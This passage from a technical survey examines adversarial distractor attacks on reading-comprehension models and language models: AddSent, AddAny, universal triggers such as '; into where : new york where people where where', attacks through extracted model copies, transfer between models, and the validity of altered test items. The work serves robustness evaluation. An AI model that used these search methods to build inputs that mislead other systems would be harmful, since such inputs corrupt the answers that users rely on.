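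The result for AddC is not comparable to the one for AddCommon, which uses the same kind of words and lowered the scores of Jia and Liang's models by about 30 points. AddC seems much weaker, but Jia and Liang ran up to six passes with extra starting strings and measured F1 instead of accuracy. The form of the answer may also matter. A SQuAD model can pick one of the inserted words as its answer, while a MovieQA model has to choose one of five fixed options, and common words rarely suggest any of them.

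### Pool size and competing answers

The three MovieQA pools differ in size as well as in the source of their words. AddC draws 20 common words for each position. AddQ and AddQA draw ten, and the rest of their pools depends on the length of the question and, for AddQA, of the wrong options. The Aziz question has nine distinct words and its wrong options contain eight more, so its pools have 20 candidates for AddC, at most 19 for AddQ and at most 27 for AddQA.

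For a question like this, AddQ does more damage than AddC with slightly fewer candidate words, so the size of the candidate pool cannot explain the difference. Size is harder to rule out for AddQA, because some MovieQA options are whole sentences, such as "His vision of Sirius being tortured was true", and four wrong options of that length could more than double the pool.

Words from the wrong options can also make a wrong answer look better supported. "Clothing" does this for one of the available answers, while "Kashmir" favours none of them. A drop under AddQA may therefore come from the extra matching words, from the competing answer they name, or from both.

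A designer could separate these effects by giving every pool the same number of candidates, filling the smaller ones with common words. Another pool could take its words from the options of a different question about the same film. Those words would be just as specific to the film but would usually not name a competing answer to the original question.

### Does the pool matter without a search?

Blohm and colleagues also tested strings before the search had changed them, and none of the pools had much effect. The convolutional models scored between 76.3% and 76.7%, compared with 76.9% without a distractor, and the recurrent models stayed within 0.1 points of their original score. The choice of pool therefore seems to matter only when a search selects from it.

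But this comparison may not have tested the wider pools. Blohm and colleagues say that every string starts as ten common words, and that words from the question and the options enter only during the search. If so, the three unsearched strings all consisted of random common words, and their scores show only that ten such words did almost no harm. The comparison is sound for AddC, where the search accounts for nearly all of the small loss.

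In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) later used the widest pool of words, without any search or queries to the model. For each question, they made one string by joining the question and all the wrong options and shuffling the words, then added it to the end of the passage. They reshuffled any string that was still too close to the original order or that contained a wrong option word for word.

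For example, one story describes a person who gets up at seven to fetch the newspaper. The question is what time they wake up, and the wrong option is "9:00 am". The added string is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?".

The table shows the accuracy of the large version of BERT on seven test sets. RACE-M and RACE-H are the middle school and high school parts of RACE.

| Test set | Chance | No distractor | Shuffled string added |
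|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 25.0% | 74.7% | 32.1% |
| MC500 | 25.0% | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| RACE-M | 25.0% | 75.6% | 41.0% |
| RACE-H | 25.0% | 64.7% | 34.5% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 87.7% | 36.2% |
| MCScript2.0 | 50.0% | 83.9% | 41.2% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 62.8% | 42.0% |

Words from the question and the wrong options, chosen without a search, cut BERT's accuracy by about half on average. A search may still be necessary to find a harmful string of common words.

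The scores below 50% on the two MCScript sets are also more informative than the low scores under AddQA. No one selected these strings for their effect on BERT, so a model that was only guessing should have scored near 50%. BERT must have chosen the wrong option more often because that option's words now appeared in the passage.

Si and colleagues did not test a string of the same length made of other words, or one made only from the question, so their result doesn't show how much each source of words contributes. Their strings also favour the wrong options, because every wrong option gains matching words in the passage, while the correct one gains only those it shares with the question or the wrong options. If the string also included the correct option's words, a drop in accuracy would be harder to explain by counting matches.

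### What each pool tests

Inserting a string drawn from a pool of common words tests whether irrelevant text changes the model's answer. The string does not resemble an answer or point to an option, so a failure is closer to oversensitivity than to overstability. Even a model that matches words with the question should be able to ignore most of these strings.

Inserting words from the question tests whether the model treats them as a sign that the answer is nearby. AddSent exploits the same tendency, but AddAny and AddQ don't put the words into a sentence that could be mistaken for a real statement, so a model that is misled by "what aziz what do" has responded to the words alone.

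An inserted sentence that uses words from the wrong options tests whether the model treats an option as supported because its words occur in the passage. Only a test with fixed options can measure this separately. The closest equivalent in a SQuAD test is a distractor that contains a fake answer.

A low score with a wide pool of words is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for narrower pools. If the designer had reported only AddQA, the convolutional models' 63-point loss could have been mistaken for extreme sensitivity to noise, although they lost only 3.5 points with common words. How the words were chosen also matters, because a string found by querying one model is fitted to that model and may mislead others much less. Si and colleagues use the same strings for every model.

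### Word pools and recent language models

Recent experiments on language models use irrelevant words, words related to the question and words from wrong options, but they do not run the same search over each pool of words in turn. Most also insert fluent text, but strings like AddC's do occur in ordinary data. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) classes ungrammatical fragments such as "history transform cover managed that hand black" as one kind of noise in web pages.

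Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an example involving irrelevant words in *The Intrusion Pathway*, where a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". They measured how preceding text changed the *logit* of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes the word's probability.

| Text placed before the sentence | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
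| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" nearly as much as the false statement about Munich did, although it shares no words with the question. The sentence about Paris shares most of its words with the question and raised the logit, apparently because it served as an example of the task. These results come from a single example, and a lower logit need not change the answer. The irrelevant texts also differ in length, so the small effect of "Calculator." does not show that random words are less harmful than a meaningful sentence of the same length.

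Kukreja and colleagues also traced part of the interference in five openly available models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, to a small set of *attention heads*. These components carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. Blocking about ten of these heads from reading the irrelevant text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, and largely preserved the benefit of relevant text. In these models, at least, the reaction to irrelevant text seems partly separate from the ability to use evidence, so inserting common words may measure something that inserting question words does not.

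The evidence on related words comes mostly from whole documents. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 56.4% of questions correctly when it received only the document with the answer. Adding one document on a related topic lowered this to 42.8%, and adding one random document lowered it to 48.6%. With 18 extra documents, accuracy was 37.8% for related ones and 55.9% for random ones. In all these prompts, the correct document was next to the question. Random documents sometimes raised accuracy, and *The Powerless Noise* (2026) generally reproduced this gain when it added random documents to those found by a search system.

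*UNREAL* (2026) finds the same order on a test set from *NOLIMA* (2025), in which the question and the sentence with the answer share as few words as possible. Passages retrieved for their relevance to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap grew with the number of passages. But related documents share more than vocabulary with the question, so none of these results isolates the effect of the words.

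The same problem affects a result for reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* reports that as distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning became longer. Making the distractors longer did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models probably spent the extra steps checking text that looked relevant. But the comparison combines random documents and chats with deliberately misleading texts. The most similar distractors probably include most of the misleading ones, so similarity may not be what lowered accuracy.

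Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, used the vocabulary closest to the AddQA pool. They took medical terms from the wrong options of exam questions and had GPT-4o write clinically irrelevant sentences containing them. In some sentences the term has a non-medical meaning, as when a patient gives their zodiac sign as Cancer. In others it applies to someone or something other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

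One question is about the virus that caused a boy's urinary infection. The added sentence reports a joke that a mystery novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, even though it noted that the virus it associated with that option does not usually cause such infections.

Terms with a non-medical meaning lowered accuracy by 2.2% to 17.8%, depending on the model, and terms about other people or animals lowered it by 1.3% to 17.9%. Proprietary models lost less than 4% on average, while general open models lost more than 10%. The proprietary reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, were the most robust. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

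These losses are far smaller than those of the convolutional and recurrent models in 2018, but Vishwanath and colleagues used one fluent sentence per question and no search. They also did not test similar sentences with medical terms that appear in none of the options, so the losses could come from the link to a wrong option, the medical vocabulary, or the presence of an odd sentence in a patient's history.

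## How the sentence is chosen and whether it fools other models

A procedure for making distractors usually produces several candidates for each question, so the designer needs a rule for choosing one. The options, from least to most access to the model, are a random pick (AddOneSent), the sentence out of up to five on which the model does worst (AddSent), a search guided by the model's answer probabilities (AddAny), and a search guided by its gradients. Greater access usually makes an attack stronger, but the resulting distractors may fool only the model used to choose them.

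### The worst of several tries

In Jia and Liang's experiments, the single BiDAF model scored 45.7 F1 with AddOneSent and 34.3 with AddSent. Both attacks draw on the same sentences, so the 11.4-point difference comes from AddSent's *worst-of-k scoring*, in which *k* distractors are tried on a question and only the worst answer counts.

Worst-of-k scoring lowers the score even if each distractor does little harm. Suppose each sentence causes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model gets through one sentence with probability 1 − *p* and through all *k* with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

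$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A model that fails on 5% of questions with one random sentence would fail on more than four times as many under worst-of-five scoring. This scoring also lowers human scores, since people make occasional mistakes too.

In practice, a model's errors on the approved sentences for a question are correlated, because those sentences are all corrections of one raw sentence and usually contain the same changed names and the same fake answer. They also share the question and the passage, so if the question is long, or the passage uses different wording, every version is more likely to mislead the model. In the extreme case, all five versions mislead the model on the same 5% of questions and none does on the rest, so trying all five finds no more errors than trying one.

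BiDAF's scores are closer to this extreme than to independence. If F1 were the share of questions answered correctly, five independent tries would reduce it to 0.457⁵, or about 2%. BiDAF's actual score of 34.3 corresponds to about 1.4 independent tries. Some of the difference may come from questions with fewer than five approved sentences.

Choosing the worst sentence also did little to change the order of the models. Jia and Liang's sixteen models averaged 46.6 F1 with AddOneSent, about 10 points more than with AddSent. Under both attacks, the two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, and the two Match-LSTM models and a simple logistic regression did worst. A random sentence, which requires no queries, would have ranked these models nearly as well.

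### From one model to another

*Transfer* is how well distractors chosen against one model also mislead another. Jia and Liang measured it by running each of their four main models on the distractors chosen against the other three. Each row of the table is one set of distractors, and each column gives one model's F1 on that set.

| Attack and target | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
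|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, Match-LSTM single | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent, Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent, BiDAF single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddSent, BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| AddAny, BiDAF single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
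| AddAny, BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

AddSent's sentences transfer well to other models. The four models averaged 31.3 on sentences chosen to fool them, 36.1 on sentences chosen to fool another model, and 43.4 on random ones. About 60% of the extra drop in score from choosing the worst sentence rather than a random one therefore carried over to other models.

AddAny's strings transfer much less. Strings that lowered the single Match-LSTM model's score to 7.6 lowered the single BiDAF model's only to 57.1. On average, models scored 6.7 on strings built against them and 51.0 on strings built against other models. A string found through thousands of queries to one model therefore lowered another model's score less than a random grammatical sentence, which requires no queries.

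This is probably because AddAny has far more strings to choose from and stops at the first one that makes the model's top answer wrong. That string may be barely enough to change that model's answer. AddSent chooses among a few sentences written without a particular model in mind, which leaves little room to exploit one model's peculiarities.

AddAny's strings transferred better to other models when they were generated against an ensemble rather than a single model. The other three models scored 41.6 on average with strings from the BiDAF ensemble, compared with 55.1 with strings from the single BiDAF model. For Match-LSTM, the averages were 50.0 with the ensemble's strings and 57.4 with the single model's. A string that misleads several copies of a model at once is less likely to depend on a quirk of one copy's training.

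Blohm and colleagues found much stronger transfer with AddQA, which searches over words from the question and the wrong options. The recurrent models scored 22.1% on strings found by searching against the convolutional models and 23.2% on their own. The convolutional models scored 21.5% on the recurrent models' strings and 13.6% on their own.

Blohm and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model have similar weaknesses. Both kinds also compare the passage with the question and options in the same way, and differ only in how they combine the comparisons. The scores are too close to the 20% expected from guessing to show how complete the transfer is. The word pool may also matter more than the search, since Si and colleagues roughly halved BERT's accuracy using the same kind of words without a search. Transferring AddQ's strings, which contain no words chosen from the wrong options, would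 have been a better test.

### One string for many questions

A distractor can also transfer from one question to another. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for *universal triggers*, strings that make a model give a chosen wrong answer to any question of a certain type. For "where" questions, they chose the answer "new york", and one search returned "; into where : new york where people where where". They put this string at the start of every passage paired with a "where" question.

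The search keeps the fake answer fixed and fills the other positions with "the". It then replaces these words using gradients. The model's *loss* *L* is low when it gives the chosen wrong answer. If *e*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word in position *i*, replacing this word with one that has the list *e*′ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$$

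The last term is the gradient, averaged over a batch of questions, and shows how the loss responds to small changes in *e*ᵢ. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every word in the model's vocabulary, while AddAny has to run the model once for each candidate. The estimate is rough because changing a word is not a small change, so the search tries the 20 most promising words for a position on the batch and keeps the five best strings before moving on.

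Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers against a BiDAF model using 2,000 questions from SQuAD's training data, and tested them on different questions. They then tried the triggers on QANet and on two versions of BiDAF with other word representations. One version used ELMo, which represents a word differently depending on its context, and the other built each word's representation from its characters.

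The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave exactly the fake answer. Other wrong answers do not count, so these figures cannot be compared with losses in F1.

| Text added | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where": "new york" alone | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Where": trigger from one BiDAF | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| "Where": trigger from two BiDAFs | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |
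| "When": "january 2014" alone | 28.6 | 19.2 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| "When": trigger from one BiDAF | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| "When": trigger from two BiDAFs | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |

Some of the apparent transfer comes from the inserted answer rather than the words the search found to put around it. Wallace and colleagues' "when" trigger, found by attacking one BiDAF model, worked on 20.8% of questions for QANet, but its answer alone, a date, worked on 19.2%. The words around the date added 15.4 points on the BiDAF model and only 1.6 on QANet.

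Searching against two BiDAF models at once, trained from different random starting values, raised the success rate in seven of nine combinations of question type and untargeted model, with "who" questions included. The success rate rose most against the ELMo version on "where" questions, from 5.9% to 30.7%.

To find out why the triggers work, Wallace and colleagues then cut each question down to its question word, such as "where?". The triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded on BiDAF every time. "Where?" specifies only that the answer is a place, so BiDAF chose the trigger's "new york" over every other place in the passage without any further information from the question.

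The surrounding words create much of this preference, and they also work with other answers. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the rest of the trigger, the success rate on BiDAF was 49.2%. Using words that often stand next to answers in SQuAD, such as "because", the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions, explains little of the effect. Wallace and colleagues made 20 random strings of such words for each question type, and the best "where" string reached only 19.9% on BiDAF, compared with 16.9% for "new york" alone.

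Word order also affects the success rate. Shuffling the words around the date in the two-model "when" trigger lowered its success rate from 39.4% to an average of 21.2%, although the best of ten shuffles reached 38.0%.

Some words in a trigger help only against the model used in the search. Removing any of them made the trigger less effective on BiDAF, but the shorter string "where new york where where where" raised the success rate on the ELMo version from 30.7% to 51.3%. Wallace and colleagues found this string by querying the ELMo version, so the higher figure does not measure transfer alone.

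### Attacking a copy of the model

AddAny needs answer probabilities, which many systems do not reveal. In *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, Nizar and Kobren (2020) therefore trained a copy of the model and searched for distractors against the copy.

Nizar and Kobren took passages from Wikipedia and made questions by drawing random words from each passage and adding a question word and a question mark. They put as many of these questions as there are in SQuAD's training set to a BERT model trained on SQuAD, then trained another BERT on its answers. When asked "By 3D the became that released the cause total lexicon, the was Doom networks?", the original model answered "multiplayer features". The copy scored 83.6 F1 on real SQuAD questions, compared with 89.9 for the original.

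Ordinary AddAny lowered the copy's score to 9.7, but the same strings left the original at 68.3. Nizar and Kobren blamed AddAny's rule of stopping as soon as the top answer is wrong, even if the correct answer is a close second. Their version continues until the *k* most probable answers all have an F1 of 0, or until it reaches the limit on passes:

$$\max_{b \in B_k} F1(b, a) = 0$$

Here *B*ₖ is the set of the copy's *k* best answers and *a* is the correct one. The copy scored 10.9 on the new strings, slightly higher than before, but the original's score fell to 42.4. Pushing the correct answer further down the copy's list made the strings much more effective against the original.

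The original model scored 53.2 under AddSent, about 11 points higher than under the attack through the copy. But Nizar and Kobren ran AddSent without the crowdworkers who correct its sentences and provide up to five versions to choose from. Liu and colleagues measured 49.9 for the same size of BERT on the full AddSent test, which would reduce the gap to about 7 points, though the two BERT models were not identical. The attack through the copy is also far weaker than a direct search with AddAny, which lowered the original's score to 5.9 using the original's own probabilities.

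The two attacks often worked on different questions. BERT answered 818 of the 1,000 questions correctly before any attack, and it still answered 260 of these correctly under both AddSent and the attack through the copy. If the attacks had succeeded independently of each other, that number would have been about 223. These two attacks of different design were therefore close to two independent tries, whereas five edits of one sentence amounted to little more than one against BiDAF.

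### Transfer between language models

Amiraz and colleagues ranked their misleading passages by distracting effect on each of seven language models, and the rankings were strongly correlated. They conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage rather than the model.

Even when the rank correlation between models is high, the size of the distracting effect can differ greatly. The passage about "On the Road Again" and *Smokey and the Bandit II* had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. It was more distracting than the passage about other Willie Nelson songs for all three models, but a designer who chose it for its effect on Falcon would have a distractor with almost no effect on the largest Llama.

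In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with something closer to a universal trigger, by adding short, irrelevant texts to maths problems. GPT-4o proposed the texts, and another model checked the answers. They searched for texts that caused errors on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then reused them on stronger reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, an ordinary sentence about how much cats sleep tripled the error rates of reasoning models.

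According to a passage of the paper quoted in the discussion under Slashdot's *Simple Text Additions Can Fool Advanced AI Reasoning Models, Researchers Find*, the search misled DeepSeek V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems (35%), with up to 20 attempts on each. DeepSeek R1 also gave wrong answers to about 114 of those 574 altered problems, a transfer rate of about 20%. This rate is hard to interpret without R1's error rate on the same problems before the additions. DeepSeek made both models, so they may share more weaknesses than models from different developers would.

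Attacks that transfer to another model can also affect the length of its reasoning. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports that maths problems altered to make Qwen3-14B write longer answers also made OpenAI's o3 write answers 3.9 times as long on one test set. This figure doesn't measure how often o3 was wrong.

### Fixed sets and searched sets

If a designer publishes the distractors found against one model as a test for all models, the test will favour the others. The single BiDAF model leads the single Match-LSTM model by 49.5 points on the AddAny strings searched against Match-LSTM, but trails it by 53.6 points on those searched against BiDAF. Each set makes its target look almost unable to answer the questions and the other model look fairly robust.

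AddSent's sentences can also change how models rank, though the effect is smaller. The single BiDAF model scored 6.9 points higher than the Match-LSTM ensemble on sentences chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM model, but 0.5 points lower when the sentences were chosen to fool the single BiDAF model.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found the same bias in tests without inserted text. One model selected difficult questions from existing tests, and 18 pretrained models were then compared on them. The filtering disproportionately hurt models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering, especially when that model was strong.

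A fixed set such as AddOneSent avoids this bias because no model was used to choose its sentences. Anyone can reuse it without a new search and compare models on the same passages. However, it does not show how badly each model can fail. Measuring that requires a separate search on each model, with the same word pool and query limit. Each score then describes the worst case the search found for that model within the limit.

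A designer who wants a harder fixed set could choose distractors that fool several models and leave those models out of the comparison. The better transfer from ensembles suggests that these distractors would depend less on any one model's weaknesses, though they could still favour models unlike the ones used to choose them.

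## Checking that the correct answer stays correct

Adversarial scoring treats every answer that differs from the reference as the model's mistake. This is fair only if the reference is still the only correct answer after the distractor is inserted. Suppose a passage names the general who captured a city, the question is "Which Muslim general captured the city?", and the inserted sentence is "The Islamic general Jeff Dean captured the city." The passage now supports two answers, but a model that answers "Jeff Dean" gets an F1 of 0, just as if it had wrongly taken the name from a sentence about another city.

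Jia and Liang found a real case of this among AddSent's distractors. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", and the new sentence still contradicted the correct answer. This probably happened because AddSent uses GloVe to find replacements for names, and the most similar word can mean nearly the same thing.

### Checking by hand

AddSent relies on crowdworkers to catch such cases. Five edit each raw sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the answer. If they reject every version, AddSent leaves the passage unchanged. The question still counts towards the average, so strict reviewing slightly raises the adversarial score.

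Jia and Liang then read 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble. The "Islamic" sentence was the only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question. They also found seven minor grammar errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters", none of which made a sentence hard to understand.

Failures are a good place to look for invalid items, because even a model that reads well will fail on them. If 1% of the failures are invalid, they account for about half a point of the ensemble's 45.8-point loss. With a sample of only 100, the true rate could be higher (the 95% confidence interval reaches about 5.4%), but even a rate of 5.4% would account for only 2.5 points.

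AddAny's search does not prevent a string from contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang also read 100 AddAny failures and found no contradictions, which is unsurprising because the strings are mostly gibberish.

### The rule against shared words

In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2020) tried to guarantee compatibility without human reviewers. Their program turns the question and a fake answer into a statement, encodes the statement as numbers, and uses gradients to shift the numbers until the decoded sentence misleads the model. It accepts a sentence only if it shares no words with the sentence that contains the correct answer. Otherwise the search continues, and the attack counts as failed if the search runs out of steps.

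An inserted sentence that shares no words with the answer sentence can still conflict with the correct answer. In the SQuAD passage on precipitation, the answer sentence describes water vapour that "falls under gravity". "Magnetism makes rain drop" shares no words with that sentence, but it gives a rival answer to the question of what makes precipitation fall. Shared words don't imply a contradiction either. AddSent's distractors repeat most of the question, often including words from the answer sentence, and hardly any of them contradict the answer.

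Some of Wang and colleagues' own examples break the rule. According to one passage, classes like IP and AM "are defined using Interactive proof systems", and the program added "We are non-consecutive defined by sammi proof system". Both sentences contain "are", "defined" and "proof", so the program may have ignored some words when it compared them.

When a T3 sentence is compatible, it is often because a detail was changed, as with AddSent. For the question "Who served his dinner?", the program added "Donald Trump serves her supper." Supper can mean dinner, so only the word "her" keeps this from being a second answer.

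### How people score on the altered passages

A designer can also test whether people still find the correct answer in the altered passages. Jia and Liang asked three crowdworkers to copy the answer from each passage and took the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent.

A loss of 13.1 points seems large for a test that is not supposed to mislead readers. But AddSent counts the worst answer to up to five versions of a passage, for people as well as for models. If F1 is treated as accuracy, people make errors on 7.4% of the original questions. Five independent tries at that rate would produce at least one error with probability

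$$1 - 0.926^5 \approx 0.32$$

The actual error rate with AddSent was 20.5%, so the scoring alone could account for the whole drop, though it probably doesn't, because some questions are hard for everyone and people's errors are therefore not fully independent. Still, their errors seem to coincide less than a model's do. The human score with AddSent is about the chance of getting two independent tries both right at the AddOneSent error rate (0.892² is 0.796). For the single BiDAF model, the equivalent number of tries is 1.4. One would expect this difference if many of the human errors were random slips.

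AddOneSent uses one sentence per question and so avoids the problem. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the BiDAF ensemble lost 33.1.

People also make different errors from the models. Jia and Liang looked at questions that people answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly under AddSent. Only 27.3% of these wrong answers came from the distractor, compared with 96.6% for the four main models. Taking 27.3% of the 13.1-point drop gives about 3.6 points, close to the loss on AddOneSent, so the distractors themselves seem to lower human scores by 3 or 4 points. This loss includes mistakes by careless readers and any cases where the distractor really did answer the question, and the scores alone don't show how many points come from each.

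### Later human checks

Wang and colleagues had crowdworkers answer questions on 100 original and 100 altered examples. The crowdworkers' score fell from 91.0 to 81.8 for the version of T3 that alters the sentence as a whole, and to 82.9 for the version that alters individual words. Because each question had only one distractor, the fair comparison is with AddOneSent, and people lost more than twice as many points under T3 as under AddOneSent. Wang and colleagues instead compare T3 with AddSent, which lowered human scores by about 14%, and consider T3's result better.

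Much of this loss may be noise. When crowdworkers' answers tied, Wang and colleagues picked one at random. Always picking the one closest to the correct answer raised the score from 82.9 to 89.2. The same change would presumably raise the score on the original passages too, so the gap would shrink by less than 6.3 points. With 100 examples, a score of 82 also has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

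Cao and colleagues altered each of 150 SQuAD questions with three different attacks and asked 63 annotators whether the correct answer was still correct. The annotators judged that it was in 85.9% of T3's examples (±3.3 points) and 79.1% of those from TASA, Cao and colleagues' own attack (±4.7). For TextFooler, which replaces words in the passage with near-synonyms and adds no sentence, the figure was 79.9% (±4.5).

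T3 probably did best because it leaves the original passage intact. TASA also rewords the answer sentence, so its invalid examples don't all come from distractors. Cao and colleagues use a model to check whether the question still has an answer after the rewording. They skip this check for distractors on the grounds that these cannot affect the correct answer, but the "Islamic" sentence shows that they can. The rates would be easier to interpret if the annotators had also judged unaltered passages, since some rejections may be due to annotator mistakes or faults in SQuAD.

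Passages edited by ordinary Wikipedia users have the same problem. Wu and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers still occurred in the edited passage. Two people then examined 210 cases in which an edit had made at least one model fail, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 86% of the cases valid. In the other 14%, the answer's presence in the passage did not guarantee that it was still correct.

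### What invalid items do to a score

The size of the effect depends on how the model does on the invalid items. If *r* is the share of invalid items, *V* the score on valid ones and *I* the score on invalid ones, the measured adversarial score is

$$A = (1-r)V + rI$$

BERT's EM fell from 80.9 to 40.1 under TASA. Suppose 20% of the items are invalid, roughly the share that the annotators rejected, and BERT got all of them wrong. Its score on the valid items would then be 40.1/0.8, or 50.1, and its real loss would be about 31 points instead of 41. Invalid items would account for about a quarter of the measured drop. If BERT did equally well on valid and invalid items, no correction would be necessary. The right correction is probably in between, because when two answers are defensible, a model will sometimes give the reference answer.

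Invalid items lower the scores of good models the most. If 20% of the items are invalid and every model gets them wrong, a model that scores 95 on the valid items scores 76 overall, while one that scores 40 on them scores 32. The gap between the two models shrinks from 55 points to 44, and even a perfect reader cannot score above 80.

Searching for the worst distractor makes an invalid one more likely to end up in the test set. If each of five candidates for a question has an independent 2% chance of being invalid, nearly 10% of questions have at least one invalid candidate. AddSent will tend to choose it, because a sentence that really answers the question is very likely to change the model's answer. A designer therefore has to check the sentences the attack selected, as Jia and Liang did, not just a random sample of candidates.

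### Is a meaningless string a fair test?

Complete gibberish rarely conflicts with the correct answer, because a string like "what aziz what do do what clothing opens do do" asserts nothing. One defense of such tests is that the correct answer plainly hasn't changed, which is less clear with some fluent distractors. Readers can skip the string, and a model should be able to as well.

However, people have a reason to skip the garbled string: they have seen such text before and know that it is not part of what the author meant. The SQuAD models of 2017 may never have had a chance to learn this, because they trained on edited Wikipedia paragraphs, in which nearly every sentence is there to inform the reader. Their failure on gibberish may show only that the test is unlike anything in their training.

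The idea that people can ignore AddAny's strings is also an assumption, though a plausible one. Jia and Liang did not test people on them, because the search needs too many queries to run against a human reader. But a designer could show people strings found by running the search against a model. The right comparison would be the models' average score of 51.0 on strings built against other models, since those strings were not fitted to the models being tested either.

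The assumption that the correct answer stays correct is weakest for strings that almost make sense. In one T3 example, the question is which group teachers in Wales can register with, and the inserted sentence is "Teachers on their group group Donald Trump." A reader who tries to repair this sentence might take it as an answer, while another will skip it. There is no clear fact about whether it contradicts the passage. AddAny, which inserts complete gibberish, is a sound test of whether a model answers from unconnected words, but the models' average of 6.7 F1 on it is a poor guide to how they read normal documents.

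### Language models as checkers

Many designers now leave the checking to a language model. For part of its test set, *Lost in the Noise* used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write distractors and to check them. The model checked whether each distractor changed the original question or its answer, and whether it contained or implied the correct answer, which would make the question easier. Together, the two checks removed 2.7% of the samples.

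A low rejection rate can mean that the distractors were good or that the checker was lenient. A model that overlooks a contradiction while writing a sentence may well overlook it again while checking. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates writing from checking when it makes wrong options for science questions. One model proposes four to six candidates, and a separate step keeps only those contradicted by specific evidence in the source. A check for inserted distractors has to do the opposite and reject any sentence that conflicts with the correct answer.

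The measured error rates come from related tasks. *SECA* (2025) describes an attack that rewords questions and uses a language model to check that their meaning hasn't changed. The checker agreed with one human annotator on 86.5% of items and with another on 80.8%. It never rejected a rewording that either annotator had accepted, but of those it passed, the first annotator rejected 22.6% and the second 32.3%. If a checker of distractors were equally lenient, a perfect reader could score as low as 77 or 68 out of 100.

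People also disagree about meaning, which is part of the difficulty. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judged whether 150 altered texts still meant the same as the originals. Their kappa was 0.634 with each other, and 0.680 and 0.639 with the language model. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, but their agreement with each other is not a very reliable standard.

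Results are better when the question is more clear-cut. In *FaithformBench* (2026), a language model alters a step in a mathematical argument to make it wrong, and a check then tests whether it is wrong. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 95.9% of these alterations and was the stricter of the two in seven of the nine disagreements. The automatic check found 2.2% of the alterations faulty. Removing these changed none of the main scores by more than 0.01, which is stronger evidence than the low rate alone that invalid items did not matter.

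Checking a sample by hand is still practical. For *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade the steps of a solution, three experts examined 500 altered solutions without knowing which attack had produced each one or how the models had graded it. For an attack that adds extra steps, they found the final answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning still sound in 96.4%. The final analysis left out invalid solutions and used 4,687 of the original 5,000.

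## Fluency against attack strength

Designers usually want distractors to be fluent, because readers can skip gibberish but have to read a well-formed sentence before they can dismiss it. Fluency may weaken the attack, however. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between language quality and attack success in their paper on the T3 attack. If this trade-off held in general, a test set of natural sentences would always understate how badly a model can fail. It is hard to check whether the trade-off is general, because measures of fluency often disagree and methods that differ in fluency usually differ in other ways too.

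### Measuring fluency

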